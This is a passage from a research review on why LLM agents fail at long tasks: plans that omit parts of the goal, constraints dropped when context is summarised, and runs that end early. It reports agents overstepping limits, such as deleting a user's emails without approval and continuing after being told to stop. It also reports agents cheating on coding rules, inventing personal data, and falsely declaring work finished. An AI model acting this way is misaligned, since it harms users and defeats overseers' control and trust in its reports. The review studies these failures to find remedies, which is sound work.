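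| Lost constraint | Lost conversation history if the message has gone; otherwise disobeyed task specification | Memory limitation if the message has gone; catastrophic forgetting if it hasn't | Loss of context, which they treat as a problem of learning and memory |
| Premature termination | A mode of its own | No category of its own; may appear as a false assumption or planning error | At least one type corresponds to the MAST mode |
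| Interpretation drift | Nearest match is task derailment | No category of its own; instruction errors and false assumptions cover misreadings but not changes over time | At least one type corresponds to task derailment; a misreading at the start belongs to the goal-interpretation stage |

Lost constraints have the clearest match, in HORIZON's two memory categories, which correspond to different remedies. The harness can restore a requirement that has dropped out of the context, but more memory alone won't help if the requirement is still there and the agent ignores it.

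Decomposition gaps have the weakest match. HORIZON's examples of planning errors include a robot that starts stacking blocks before clearing the space, and an agent that deletes a database backup before the data transfer is complete. In both cases the agent took a step at the wrong time, but a decomposition gap may involve no wrong step. For example, every booking in the €9,300 trip was within its cap, and reordering the bookings would not have saved the €300.

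Suppose the Lisbon hotel has stairs. Perhaps no subtask mentioned step-free access, or the harness trimmed the message that did. The agent might also have seen the requirement and ignored it, or decided that a lift to the lobby was good enough. MAST's "disobeyed task specification" mode fits all four cases, so its 11.8% share doesn't measure the rate of decomposition gaps or of lost constraints. It isn't an upper limit on gaps either, because an annotator might label the budget overrun as missing verification instead.

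### How reliable are the labels?

The three studies report agreement between two people, and between a person and a model.

| Labels | Two people | Person and model |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Li and colleagues, GitHub failure types | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Li and colleagues, failure types from papers | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The kappas aren't directly comparable, because the samples differ and choosing among 65 types is harder than choosing among seven. But even 0.61 is far better than chance, so the labels aren't arbitrary.

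In HORIZON, the judge agreed with one annotator more closely than the two annotators agreed with each other. The judge may have applied the definitions the way that annotator did, so the closer agreement doesn't mean it is more accurate than a person. The GitHub labels show the same pattern, and there the model's suggestions also served as candidate labels, which may have biased the annotator towards them. The HORIZON sample is also small. Forty runs with one failure each, spread evenly across seven categories, would give about six examples per category.

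HORIZON's examples suggest why people disagree. In one, a robot is told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl and puts it in the matching one. Wang and colleagues use this to illustrate an instruction error, because the robot failed to interpret the word. They also use a mismatching-bowl task to illustrate a false assumption, because the robot assumed it was doing the more common matching task. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases, and a trace may not contain enough evidence to choose between the two explanations.

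LLM judges also disagree with each other. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, several judges received the same inputs and failure definitions but gave different answers about the detailed cause. The task was difficult because the judges saw only the system's final response and the correct answer. A judge that can read the whole trace has more information, so the result is mainly evidence against diagnosing failures from the final answer alone.

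Labels can change meaning as other researchers adopt them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to agents that forecast together, and finds no clean match for a case in which the agents anchored on a midpoint. It gives mode 2.4 as the closest match and describes that mode as agents arriving at different interpretations of the same target, but in MAST, mode 2.4 is withholding information. Combining counts from different papers by mode number would therefore mix different kinds of failure.

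### Do the labels identify causes?

A failure label may describe what went wrong without identifying the cause. "Incorrect verification", for example, means that the system approved a bad result, but an earlier mistake had made the result bad. Rejecting the result might have helped the user but would not have prevented that mistake.

Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that their LLM judge may conflate root causes. They also found failure labels in runs that succeeded. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports the same for newer models, with incorrect verification in 66–94% of failed traces and 14–50% of successful ones. The label is clearly associated with failure but does not guarantee it.

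Wang and colleagues partly address this by letting a run carry several labels. An annotator can then record both that a plan went wrong and that the agent had forgotten a constraint, which suggests keeping a list of constraints rather than training the agent to plan better. Two labels are more informative than one, but they show only that both problems occurred. The annotator still has to infer that forgetting caused the bad plan.

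The cause assigned to a failure can also depend on the taxonomy. Wang and colleagues discuss an incident in which two agents relayed messages to each other indefinitely, and they call it a planning error because the agents had no check for loops. In MAST, the natural labels would be step repetition or not knowing when to stop. All of these labels are reasonable, but counts based on them would point to different remedies.

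To get closer to the cause, Li and colleagues have annotators label the stage where the defect entered the work if there is evidence of it, and otherwise the first visible sign of trouble. They also looked for fixes in 50 episodes and found 17. They had attributed ten of those failures to something outside the agent, and developers had fixed all ten outside it. They had attributed the other seven to the agent, and developers had fixed four of them in the agent itself. This gives some support to the distinction between the agent and its surroundings, but 17 cases are too few to tell us much about finer distinctions, such as between a forgotten constraint and a faulty plan.

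A more direct test is to change the suspected cause and run the task again. If the agent picks a step-free hotel once the harness repeats the requirement, forgetting is a good explanation for the original failure. Cemri and colleagues did change the design of some systems, but their counts come from labelling the original traces.

### Do the counts still apply?

MAST's traces come from models of 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o. An agent from late 2026 can work for much longer, and there is no reason to expect its failures in the same proportions. Failures also vary between models of the same period. *MAESTRO* found characteristic patterns of failure for each model it tested.

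Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough, because many failures come from how the system is organised. A capable agent can still fail if nobody passes it the requirement. Wang and colleagues likewise doubt that stronger models alone will fix planning and memory failures. These are good reasons to expect some of the same types of failure to persist, but not to expect their shares of the labels, such as 6.2% for premature termination, to stay the same.

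The more recent publication dates don't solve this problem. HORIZON came out in 2026 but tested models from 2025, and the GitHub searches behind the October 2026 taxonomy ended in August 2025. Li and colleagues did apply their finished taxonomy to 12 later papers, from July 2025 to September 2026, and could place 68 of 69 failure records in an existing type. The exception was a case of "context collapse", which may need a type of its own. They kept these records out of the main counts, so the test shows that the categories still cover what researchers report, but not whether the proportions have changed.

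## When does the plan leave out part of the goal?

A plan can leave out part of the goal in at least five ways. It may omit a subtask, omit the step that joins the results, fail to divide a shared limit among the subtasks, accept an output that the next step can't use, or let one subtask undo another. A missing subtask is the easiest to spot, since anyone can compare the list of subtasks with the request, and strong models may have come closest to fixing this problem. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored plans before any agent acted on them and found that only 2.9% of GPT-5's plans lacked a required subtask, but 16.4% broke one of the task's constraints.

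### A missing subtask

The Lisbon plan is a clear example because it has no step for informing finance. A subtask can also cover only part of what the user asked for. If "confirm everything" becomes "confirm the hotel", the flights and the meeting room may stay unconfirmed even though the plan has a confirmation step.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) gives a real example from a car search. A person's plan included filtering for Audis made between 1992 and 2015. The model's plan filtered for cars from before 2015, which drops the lower limit and excludes 2015 itself. An agent could carry out that step perfectly and still show the user a car from 1985.

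A plan can also name every goal but leave out the steps to reach them. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that first proposes high-level goals and then fills in how to carry them out. Without the second stage, its plans for the hardest tasks still covered 90.5% of the goals, compared with 92.2% for the full system, but their coverage of the steps in a reference solution fell from 89.2% to 19.4%.

### No step to join the results

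Suppose three subagents book the flights, the hotel and the meeting room, and each picks the three days in May when its own booking is cheapest. Each booking is valid, but they are for different days. The plan needed a subtask that set the dates first, or at least one that compared them before the subagents paid.

The finance tasks in *SkillHorizon* rely heavily on joining steps, since the final release depends on every stage's closure. An agent that planned only to "process every package" could produce hundreds of correct outputs without producing the release. The longest tasks have 24 stages, and each closure depends on the one before it, so missing one near the start would block almost everything after it.

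In these tasks, a package counts as done only once the agent has used it to close a stage, so a missing joining step looks like many missing parts. The scores don't show whether the plan omitted the step or the agent stopped before reaching it.

### A limit that nobody divides

The €9,300 trip went over budget because the caps added up to more than the limit. Deadlines can cause the same kind of failure. Suppose the hotel and meeting room bookings must each be confirmed by the end of Friday, and the agent can write to finance only after both are confirmed. If both confirmations arrive at 6 p.m. on Friday, each subtask has met its deadline, but everyone in finance has already gone home.

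Business workflows have many such limits. In the maintenance tasks that Liu and colleagues built, repairs share limited crews, spare parts and flow capacity. In the document tasks, according to the brief, pages share capacity across teams and across stages that aren't next to each other. A page can therefore stay within its own allocation but still use capacity that a much later page needs.

Sometimes no way of dividing the budget works. If the cheapest acceptable flights, hotel and meeting room together cost €9,200, which is over budget, the agent should go back to the user. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving models tasks with contradictory constraints. GPT-5 declined 80% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 72%, so both still produced plans for some impossible tasks.

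### An output that the next step can't use

Suppose the hotel subtask counts as complete once there is a confirmation for 12 rooms. The hotel sends one made out to the employee named on the request. Finance can pay only invoices addressed to the company, so the subtask passed its test but produced something the next step can't use.

*SkillHorizon* has the best measurements of this problem, from social-media tasks in which agents run campaigns in waves and later waves build on reports from earlier ones. The agent chooses the inputs for a supplied script, runs it, and submits the result to the next operation. Liu and colleagues found 24,713 submissions that matched an earlier script output on the post's identity, the list of past publications and the audience loads. The next operation rejected 3,387 of them.

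The rejection rate, averaged over runs, was 3.4% on 64K tasks and rose with every band to 16.5% at 1M. If the agent gives a script an incomplete list of past publications or an outdated audience load, the result can be unacceptable even when the arithmetic is right.

Outdated or wrong audience loads account for 1,222 of the rejections, and the time or status of a post accounts for another 366. The other 1,799 involve the required historical sources, format errors, or errors in looking up a post.

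A plausible reason for the rise with task size is that larger tasks have more history to select from and more time for a load to change. A 64K task has nine posts in two waves, while a 1M task has roughly 100 posts in 10 to 13 waves. Lost context also seems to contribute. In the social-media runs where Liu and colleagues could compare both conditions, agents passed the first check 95.4% of the time when the earlier outputs they needed were still in the context window, and 86.8% of the time when a summary had replaced them.

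Most of these rejections probably didn't cause the task to fail. In the same comparison, every check eventually passed, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 80% of the social-media tasks at 1M. The problem was also rare in the manufacturing tasks, where the next operation accepted all but one of 1,495 matching submissions.

As with the hotel rooms on hold, a rejected submission reveals a decomposition gap if the agent defined the subtask as "run the script" rather than "get the post accepted."

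### One subtask undoes another

The agent has booked a meeting room in Lisbon for Wednesday afternoon. To save €200, it then moves everyone's return flight from Wednesday evening to Wednesday morning. The flight is within its cap and the room is confirmed, but everyone will have left Lisbon before the meeting.

Checking each subtask once, when the agent finishes it, can't catch this. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a plan is valid only if every action is possible when the agent takes it and the final state satisfies the goal. The Lisbon plan fails the second condition because an earlier result no longer holds at the end.

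Measurements of agents undoing their own work are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns outside changes that invalidate finished work. In Liu and colleagues' document tasks, an amendment can affect 2 to 29 pages that the agent has already published. An agent that crosses each page off a list and never returns to it would deliver outdated pages.

In some of their maintenance tasks, supply conditions change after the agent has made progress, so it has to renew certifications or revise repairs. Averaged across the five models, agents completed 56.8% of these tasks and 65.6% of the ordinary ones. The changes may not explain the whole difference, since the two sets may differ in other ways. Because the simulated business causes the changes, the comparison also doesn't show how often one subtask spoils another.

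### How often is the plan incomplete?

Scoring a plan before anyone acts on it is the most direct way to find out when plans leave out part of the goal, because neither luck nor clumsy execution can affect the result. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models 1,109 tasks that called for a complete plan and a sequence of tool calls. An LLM judge then marked the errors in each plan, which could have more than one.

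| Model | Correct plans | Missing subtask | Broken constraint | Faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 6.5% | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 4.5% | 24.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 31.9% | 28.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 33.5% | 43.7% | 36.4% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4% | 47.9% | 49.7% | 45.1% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, missing subtasks fell by a factor of more than 11, but broken constraints fell by a factor of less than three. The newest models tested date from 2025, so agents of late 2026 may well do better on both. Some columns also mix decomposition gaps with other errors. "Faulty logic" includes missing prerequisites, which are gaps, but also steps in an impossible order. "Broken constraint" would include an undivided budget, which is a gap, but also a plan that ignores an instruction about tools.

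Aghzal and colleagues also found few outright omissions. They compared plans from GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, with human plans for 104 tasks on live websites. The model's plans left out 4.2% of the human steps and only partly covered another 5.7%. More often, the model split one human step into several or added steps that matched nothing in the human plan.

The 4.2% rate is per step, so the rate per plan can be higher. The human plans averaged three steps, and about 10% of steps were missing or incomplete. If these lapses were independent, roughly 27% of plans would contain at least one. Some lapses wouldn't matter, because a website often offers more than one route to the same result.

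*OrchBench* (2026), which scores plans for teams of agents, likewise found that coverage stayed high in most settings. The main problems in larger plans were overlapping subtasks and poorly defined dependencies. Together with Sun's results, this suggests that problems in recent plans more often involve the relations between subtasks than missing subtasks.

A plan can score high on coverage and still leave out part of the goal. *EffGen* (2026) calls a decomposition good if it covers more than 90% of the task's aspects, so a plan that omits one of 12 requirements could pass. Other evaluations set a better standard. For example, the judge in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) decides whether a plan would fully answer the question if an agent executed it perfectly.

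### What do failed runs show?

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, examined failed runs of three multi-agent systems by hand. They attribute 34.48% of the failures in AutoGen-Code to decomposition errors, and none in RCLAgent or SWE-Agent.

The paper doesn't report how many cases were examined, but the smallest numbers that fit its percentages are 29 for AutoGen-Code, 19 for RCLAgent and 39 for SWE-Agent. If those are the actual numbers, the 34.48% for AutoGen-Code is 10 of 29 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 53%. Finding none among RCLAgent's 19 failures is compatible with a true rate as high as about 17%.

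The categories may also explain part of the contrast. More than half of RCLAgent's failures are labeled "critical trace miss", meaning that the system overlooked important evidence. If it did so because no subtask covered that evidence, another researcher might have labeled the failure a decomposition error.

For AutoGen-Code, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of coding agents, *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025), so the two sources aren't fully separate. Lu, Li and Huo ran 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling on three frameworks (TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen), using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now long out of date. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed, a completion rate of about 50%.

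Lu and colleagues describe three kinds of planning error. In improper decomposition, the planner produces steps that are illogical or don't suit the task. In failed self-refinement, it keeps repeating subtasks that have already failed. In unrealistic planning, the steps sound sensible but the other agents can't carry them out. Lu and colleagues don't report how often each error occurs.

In their example of the most common planning failure, a user asked for a check on whether two variables had a linear relationship. The planner added an unnecessary subtask asking the user to confirm the use of linear analysis, which the request had already specified, and the work stopped there. A bad plan can therefore stop a task without leaving out any part of the goal, so a count of planning errors will overstate how often plans leave something out.

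*ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, has the same difficulty. It places 21 of 63 failures under planning and state tracking. That group includes agents that omitted a prerequisite, but also agents that repeated steps they had already finished or kept going after reaching the goal.

Other methods miss gaps in the plan. *Aegis* (2025) classifies 142 failed runs by the first subtask that went wrong. No subtask went wrong in the €9,300 trip, so this method can't classify its failure.

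### What does splitting the task gain?

Splitting a task into subtasks can leave out part of the goal, but it can also help an agent finish. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, tested this on a phone agent from Minitap, where most of them work. The system has five agents: one plans, one tracks subgoals, one reads the phone's state, one decides what to do, and one turns those decisions into actions.

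On 90 tasks in Android apps, the full system succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% for a single-agent version with nearly all the same safeguards. The difference is 26.1 points (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 35.6).

On 62 short tasks with simple web controls, splitting the work brought no benefit. The full system succeeded on 70.2% and the single agent on 78.2%. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.076), but the full system cost $0.63 per task, compared with $0.38 for the single agent. An agent has less to lose track of in a short task, so dividing the task helps less.

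The 26.1-point gain doesn't come only from the list of subgoals, because the experiment also removed the separation of roles. Favreau and colleagues also replaced the models behind every role except the decision-maker with a much smaller one, and success barely changed. When they weakened the decision-maker as well, success fell to 10.0%. The gain may therefore come more from giving the decision-maker a short, focused context than from the quality of the plan.

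### When does replanning repair a gap?

Agents can revise a plan partway through, but only if something prompts them. In the web agents that Aghzal and colleagues tested, a checker examines each subgoal, and repeated failure triggers a new plan. Such a system can recover when a hotel is full, but it would not replan the €9,300 trip, because all three bookings passed their checks.

The social-media submissions in *SkillHorizon* were easier to repair because the next operation rejected them and returned a reason. But even visible failures become harder to fix as tasks grow. Across all seven settings, agents eventually met 88.7% of the goals that had failed a check at 64K, but 74.1% at 1M. The share of failed goals they never checked again rose from 5.4% to 10.1%.

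Comparing the result with the original request can reveal a requirement that no subtask covered. Before a run ends, Favreau and colleagues' system checks every requirement of the goal against fresh evidence from the phone. If any requirement is unmet or only partly met, the agent plans again, at most twice. Removing this check lowered success by 3.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 10.6 points to a gain of 3.3, so the experiment doesn't establish that the check helped. Few of the plans may have left out a requirement, which would have given the check little to find.

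Replanning can also appear to create gaps. In tests by Aghzal and colleagues, one round of replanning substantially improved task success. But when the model wrote its plans in PDDL, a formal language that states what each step requires and changes, the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Revised plans may list only the remaining work, so that finished steps count as missing, but this can't fully explain the rise because plans in ordinary language didn't show it.

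Acting step by step does not automatically make up for weak planning. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, every model did worse when acting step by step than when planning everything in advance, and none succeeded on more than 40% of the tasks. An agent that can observe the results of its actions should do at least as well as one that can't, since it could write the full plan first and then follow it.

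Fixing the plan before acting avoids some of these problems. Sun and colleagues had three models revise their plans using the benchmark's error categories, then carry them out on 400 tasks in two simulated settings. Both the plans and the results improved. Revising early is also easier because the agent hasn't yet committed to anything. If the Lisbon agent adds up the bill only after paying €4,800 for non-refundable flights, it has €4,200 left for a hotel and a meeting room that together cost €4,500.

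## How do agents lose constraints they were given?

An agent can lose a constraint even when its plan covers everything. Take the Lisbon offsite's requirement for step-free rooms. The agent may book the hotel hundreds of steps after reading it, and several things can go wrong in between:

- The lead agent leaves the requirement out of the hotel subagent's instructions.
- The harness cuts it when it shortens the conversation to save space.
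- The model still has the requirement in its context but stops acting on it.
- The model weighs it against a more immediate aim, such as a low price, and the other aim wins.

The best measurements are of constraints lost through the harness, the software that runs the agent. In experiments from 2026, agents that had obeyed a rule often broke it after the harness replaced the conversation containing it with a summary. Putting the rule back prevented many of the violations, and in some tests all of them.

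The finished product often doesn't show where the agents lost a constraint. Cemri and colleagues describe a case from ChatDev, a framework in which several agents play the roles of a software company. The user asked for a version of the word game Wordle and ruled out a fixed word list, but the program used one. The agent that wrote the code may never have received the instruction, or it may have received it and still used a fixed list because that was easier. The program would look the same either way, but passing the instruction on more carefully would have helped only if the agent had never received it.

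### The instruction doesn't reach the subtask

A hotel subagent told only to "book 12 rooms for at most €3,200" can find a good hotel with stairs and truthfully report success, and its own trace would show no mistake.

Constraints can also get lost when a subtask reports its result. In Zheng and colleagues' harness, later subtasks receive each earlier subtask's answer and files, but not the detailed record of how the agent produced them. Suppose the agent learns while comparing hotels that one hotel's lift is out of service until June. If its answer gives only that hotel's name and price, the booking subtask won't receive the information about the lift.

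Few studies directly measure how agents lose constraints this way, and MAST's labels don't reliably separate it from other failures. The evidence is much better for a similar hand-off, in which an agent writes a summary and then continues from it.

### The summary leaves it out

When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness typically prompts the model to summarise the work so far. The harness then discards the conversation and the model carries on from the summary, a process called context compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the agent won't see that rule again unless the user repeats it or a file contains it.

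Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported such a case in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. According to her account, which Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. Her screenshots show the agent running commands to clear out old email while she sent three messages telling it to stop.

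The compaction explanation is Yue's own, and she wasn't certain of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed something. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. They may not have reached the model in time, or the model may not have followed them. Accounts of the damage differ, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

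In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and was told to suggest deletions but not to act without approval. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. The agent then received a scripted message that told it to continue but did not approve any deletions.

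Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the constraint in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the constraint (37%).

Losing the constraint made a violation much more likely but far from certain. The sessions combine 20 random seeds with five wordings of "continue", so they are not 100 independent trials. The agent also received the prompt to continue only after compaction, so the prompt itself may explain some of the difference from the earlier period.

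### Which constraints do summaries drop?

The inbox experiment used one constraint and one model. In a broader test, the same researchers wrote 15 constraints and inserted each into the first user message of 50 long conversations in each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. They then compacted the conversations in several ways and had another model judge whether the constraint was still there. On average, only 17% of the constraints remained after compaction.

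That average includes two methods that don't ask a language model for a summary, and those kept essentially nothing. The chat conversations were also artificial. Each joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could easily treat an instruction near the start as out of date. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 real constraints that the researchers found in GitHub issues coding agents had worked on.

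Several things improved the odds:

- **A shorter conversation.** In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% when the conversation was only 10,000 tokens long.
- **A later position.** Most of the methods kept a constraint more often when it came near the end of the conversation.
- **Firmer wording.** Calling the constraint important raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0% with one summarising prompt, and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another.

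Most of these summaries came from small or older models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on long programming tasks. In each task, the agent had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy it could run but not read. It had three rules: don't copy the existing program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The instructions for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

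The first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Once a rule is missing from one summary, the next has nothing to copy it from. Some of the increase may also be because the models compacted at different rates, so the later averages give more weight to those that compacted often.

The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never omitted all three, while GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may write better summaries.

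Benchmark scores barely reflect these losses. Compacting the context more often had no clear effect on the quality of work by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. An agent that forgets its progress can reread its own files, but those files don't contain the rule against using the internet.

Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. An LLM judge checked whether each of 269 constraints survived the next summary, and 81% did. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of the constraints about which features to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. By analogy, a summary of the Lisbon task would probably keep "book a hotel for 12" but could well drop "don't pay any deposits without asking".

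The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a workplace rule, such as never emailing people outside the company, and later asked them to break it. GLM-5.1 broke its rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. With only 15 runs of each kind, the percentages are rough, but the difference is large.

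Shorter summaries also lost the rule more often. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept it fell from 88% to 23%.

### Was the constraint missing or ignored?

HORIZON, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has two memory categories that distinguish how an agent loses a constraint. The failure is a memory limitation if the constraint is no longer in the context, and catastrophic forgetting if it is still there but the agent doesn't use it.

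In one of the benchmark's examples of catastrophic forgetting, an agent shopping online must buy a new item. It correctly applies the "Condition: New" filter, but after a long series of pages it puts a renewed item in the cart, although the requirement is still in its context. The agent may have treated the requirement as done once it set the filter. But the requirement applies to the item it buys, whichever page the item comes from.

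If the harness had cut the requirement before the agent chose the item, the same purchase would be a memory limitation. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs the exact text the model received just before it added the item to the cart. The complete trace isn't enough, because it may contain messages that the harness had already removed from the model's context.

Another way to tell is to restore the constraint and run the step again. Chen did this with GLM-5.1:

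| What the model could read | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, including the rule | 0% |
| Summary without the rule | 60% |
| The same summary with the rule restored | 0% |

In these runs, GLM-5.1 failed because the rule was missing, and it had no difficulty obeying the rule when it was present. But the full conversation was only about 5,900 tokens long, a small fraction of what a current agent can read, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.1 would still follow the rule in a 200,000-token conversation.

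Some evidence suggests that models ignore constraints in longer conversations. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage, who found that models become less likely to follow prohibitions as a conversation grows, but keep following instructions to do something. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% on short versions of tasks to below 10% when a longer history surrounded the same tasks, even though the relevant information was still in the context. The study attributed the drop mainly to agents losing track of the objective and getting stuck in loops, so the result reflects more than lost constraints.

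TravelPlanner provides an early example of models failing to use constraints they had been given. In 2024, 0.6% of GPT-4's plans passed every check.

Missed constraints compound as missed subtasks do: a model that met each of ten constraints 60% of the time, independently, would meet all ten in 0.6% of plans. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, the benchmark's error analysis attributes failures to agents losing track of constraints, but also to agents concentrating on one subgoal or failing to look up what they needed, so the 0.6% doesn't measure forgetting alone. Later systems did much better, particularly those that combined a stronger model with an external program to check the plan.

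### The constraint loses to a nearer aim

Sometimes an agent breaks a constraint because it gets in the way of the current step. In another HORIZON example, an agent told not to invent personal information has to complete a contact form. The form requires a name and an email address, so the agent makes them up. HORIZON labels this a false assumption, meaning that the agent thought placeholder details were acceptable. But the agent may equally have understood the instruction and put finishing the form first.

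Salle and colleagues found stronger evidence in the programming tasks. Some agents began cheating before the first compaction, for example by using the original program in a way the rules prohibited. The rules were still in their context, so a bad summary can't explain why they started. Cheating may even lead to bad summaries, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to copy it into its summary.

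The inbox experiment also suggests that two aims can compete. In one session reproduced in the paper, the summary omitted the need for approval and changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails. When the researchers repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. In those sessions, the agent may also have had a summary that described its task as deleting emails.

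It's hard to tell from an agent's actions alone whether it overlooked a constraint or overrode it. Suppose a user needs a hotel without stairs, and the agent books a cheap one with stairs. If the agent never mentions access in its messages, it probably overlooked the requirement. If it writes that one flight of stairs is acceptable at this price, it considered the requirement and overrode it. Reminding the agent about the stairs may help in the first case, but in the second it needs to know that a low price doesn't justify an exception.

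### How well do the remedies work?

Most of the tested remedies keep the constraint in front of the agent. Zheng and colleagues' harness also checks the result at the end.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the constraint once after compaction | Inbox sessions with unapproved deletions | 30% | 13% | *Lost in Context Compaction* |
| Keep a separate list of constraints | Constraints still available, tool-use setting | 11.6% | 93.7% | *Lost in Context Compaction* |
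| Keep a separate list of constraints | Answers that followed the constraint, same setting | 54.4% | 96.2% | *Lost in Context Compaction* |
| Add the rule back after every compaction | Runs that broke a rule, seven models | 30% | 0% | Chen |
| Check the result against the original request | Average task score | 0.771 | 0.804 | Zheng and colleagues |

Keeping constraints in a separate list is the best-supported remedy. In the version that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested, a small language model reads each user message and adds any constraints to the list. After compaction, the harness attaches the list to the summary. This method preserved more than 90% of the constraints in all three settings. Asking the summariser to pay special attention to constraints also helped, but the summaries kept fewer than 40% of them in the chat setting.

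The figures for following the constraint come mainly from questions with two possible answers, only one of which respected it. A model that was never given the constraint could get about half of them right by guessing, so 54.4% is close to chance. The same pattern appeared in a smaller check in which the agent used tools and wrote its own responses. Still, choosing the right answer is easier than respecting a constraint throughout a long job.

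Chen's method, pinning, adds the exact wording of the rule back after every compaction. It takes only about 47 tokens. It didn't make agents refuse too much. They completed 99% of the permitted actions with the pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was simply part of the conversation. Pinning also worked when the important rule was among 15 irrelevant ones.

Both methods depend on recognising the constraint. "Don't email anyone outside the company" is easy to pick out and quote. But a user might mention only that a colleague uses a wheelchair and leave the agent to infer that the hotel must be accessible. A list built only from user messages would also miss a requirement in an attached policy document. And when the user withdraws a constraint, someone or something has to remove it from the list.

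A simpler option is to keep the user's first message intact. Zheng and colleagues' harness does this when it compresses the rest of the conversation. In Chen's tests, the oldest message contained the rule, and agents never broke the rule under a method that kept that message. Keeping the first message won't protect a constraint that the user adds later, such as "one of the guests is vegan".

Saving the whole conversation to a file lets an agent recover anything it has lost, but it won't look there unless it detects that something may be missing. When Salle and colleagues tried this, it didn't improve task scores for any model, and on one benchmark it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether it helped agents follow the rules.

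A final check can catch a lost constraint whatever the cause, as long as the verifier reads the original request. But the measured benefit is small. On 104 everyday tasks, adding a check and a repair stage to Zheng and colleagues' simplest harness raised the average score by 3.3 points. The harness made repairs in only 3.9% of cases, so if the check affects scores only through repairs, each repair would have had to add about 85 points out of 100 on average to produce that gain. Some of the gain is therefore probably chance variation between runs. A final check also comes too late to prevent an agent from deleting an email or making a non-refundable booking.

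A rule built into a tool applies even when the rule is no longer in the model's context. If the email tool had blocked any deletion without a recorded approval, the inbox agent couldn't have deleted those messages, whatever its summary left out. A payment tool could block any booking that took the cost of the Lisbon trip above €9,000. This argument is based on how such tools work, not on a measured improvement, and it applies only to conditions that a program can test. The payment tool can check the price of a room, but it may have no data on whether there are stairs.

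## Why do agents stop before the goal is met?

In most harnesses, a run ends when the model decides it has finished, and the model is often wrong. About nine in ten failed runs in *SkillHorizon* ended with the agent submitting a final answer rather than hitting a limit. On the longest tasks, more than half of the failed final answers came from agents that had done less than a quarter of the work and still had over half their tool calls left.

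Researchers have measured these early stops better than they have explained them. An agent may treat finished subtasks as proof that the whole job is done, or rely on a check that is too weak. It may have no clear condition for stopping, or another agent that shares its mistaken belief may approve the work. Stricter stopping rules can help, but they can also keep an agent working after the goal is met.

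### How a run ends

A run can end when the model stops on its own, when a verifier approves the work, when the run reaches a limit on time, steps or tool calls, or when the software breaks.

Suppose the Lisbon agent has booked the flights and the hotel but not the meeting room. If its last message is "Everything is booked", it has terminated prematurely. If the harness cuts it off after 90 minutes while it is still comparing rooms, it has run out of time. The user gets the same incomplete trip either way, but a longer time limit would help only in the second case.

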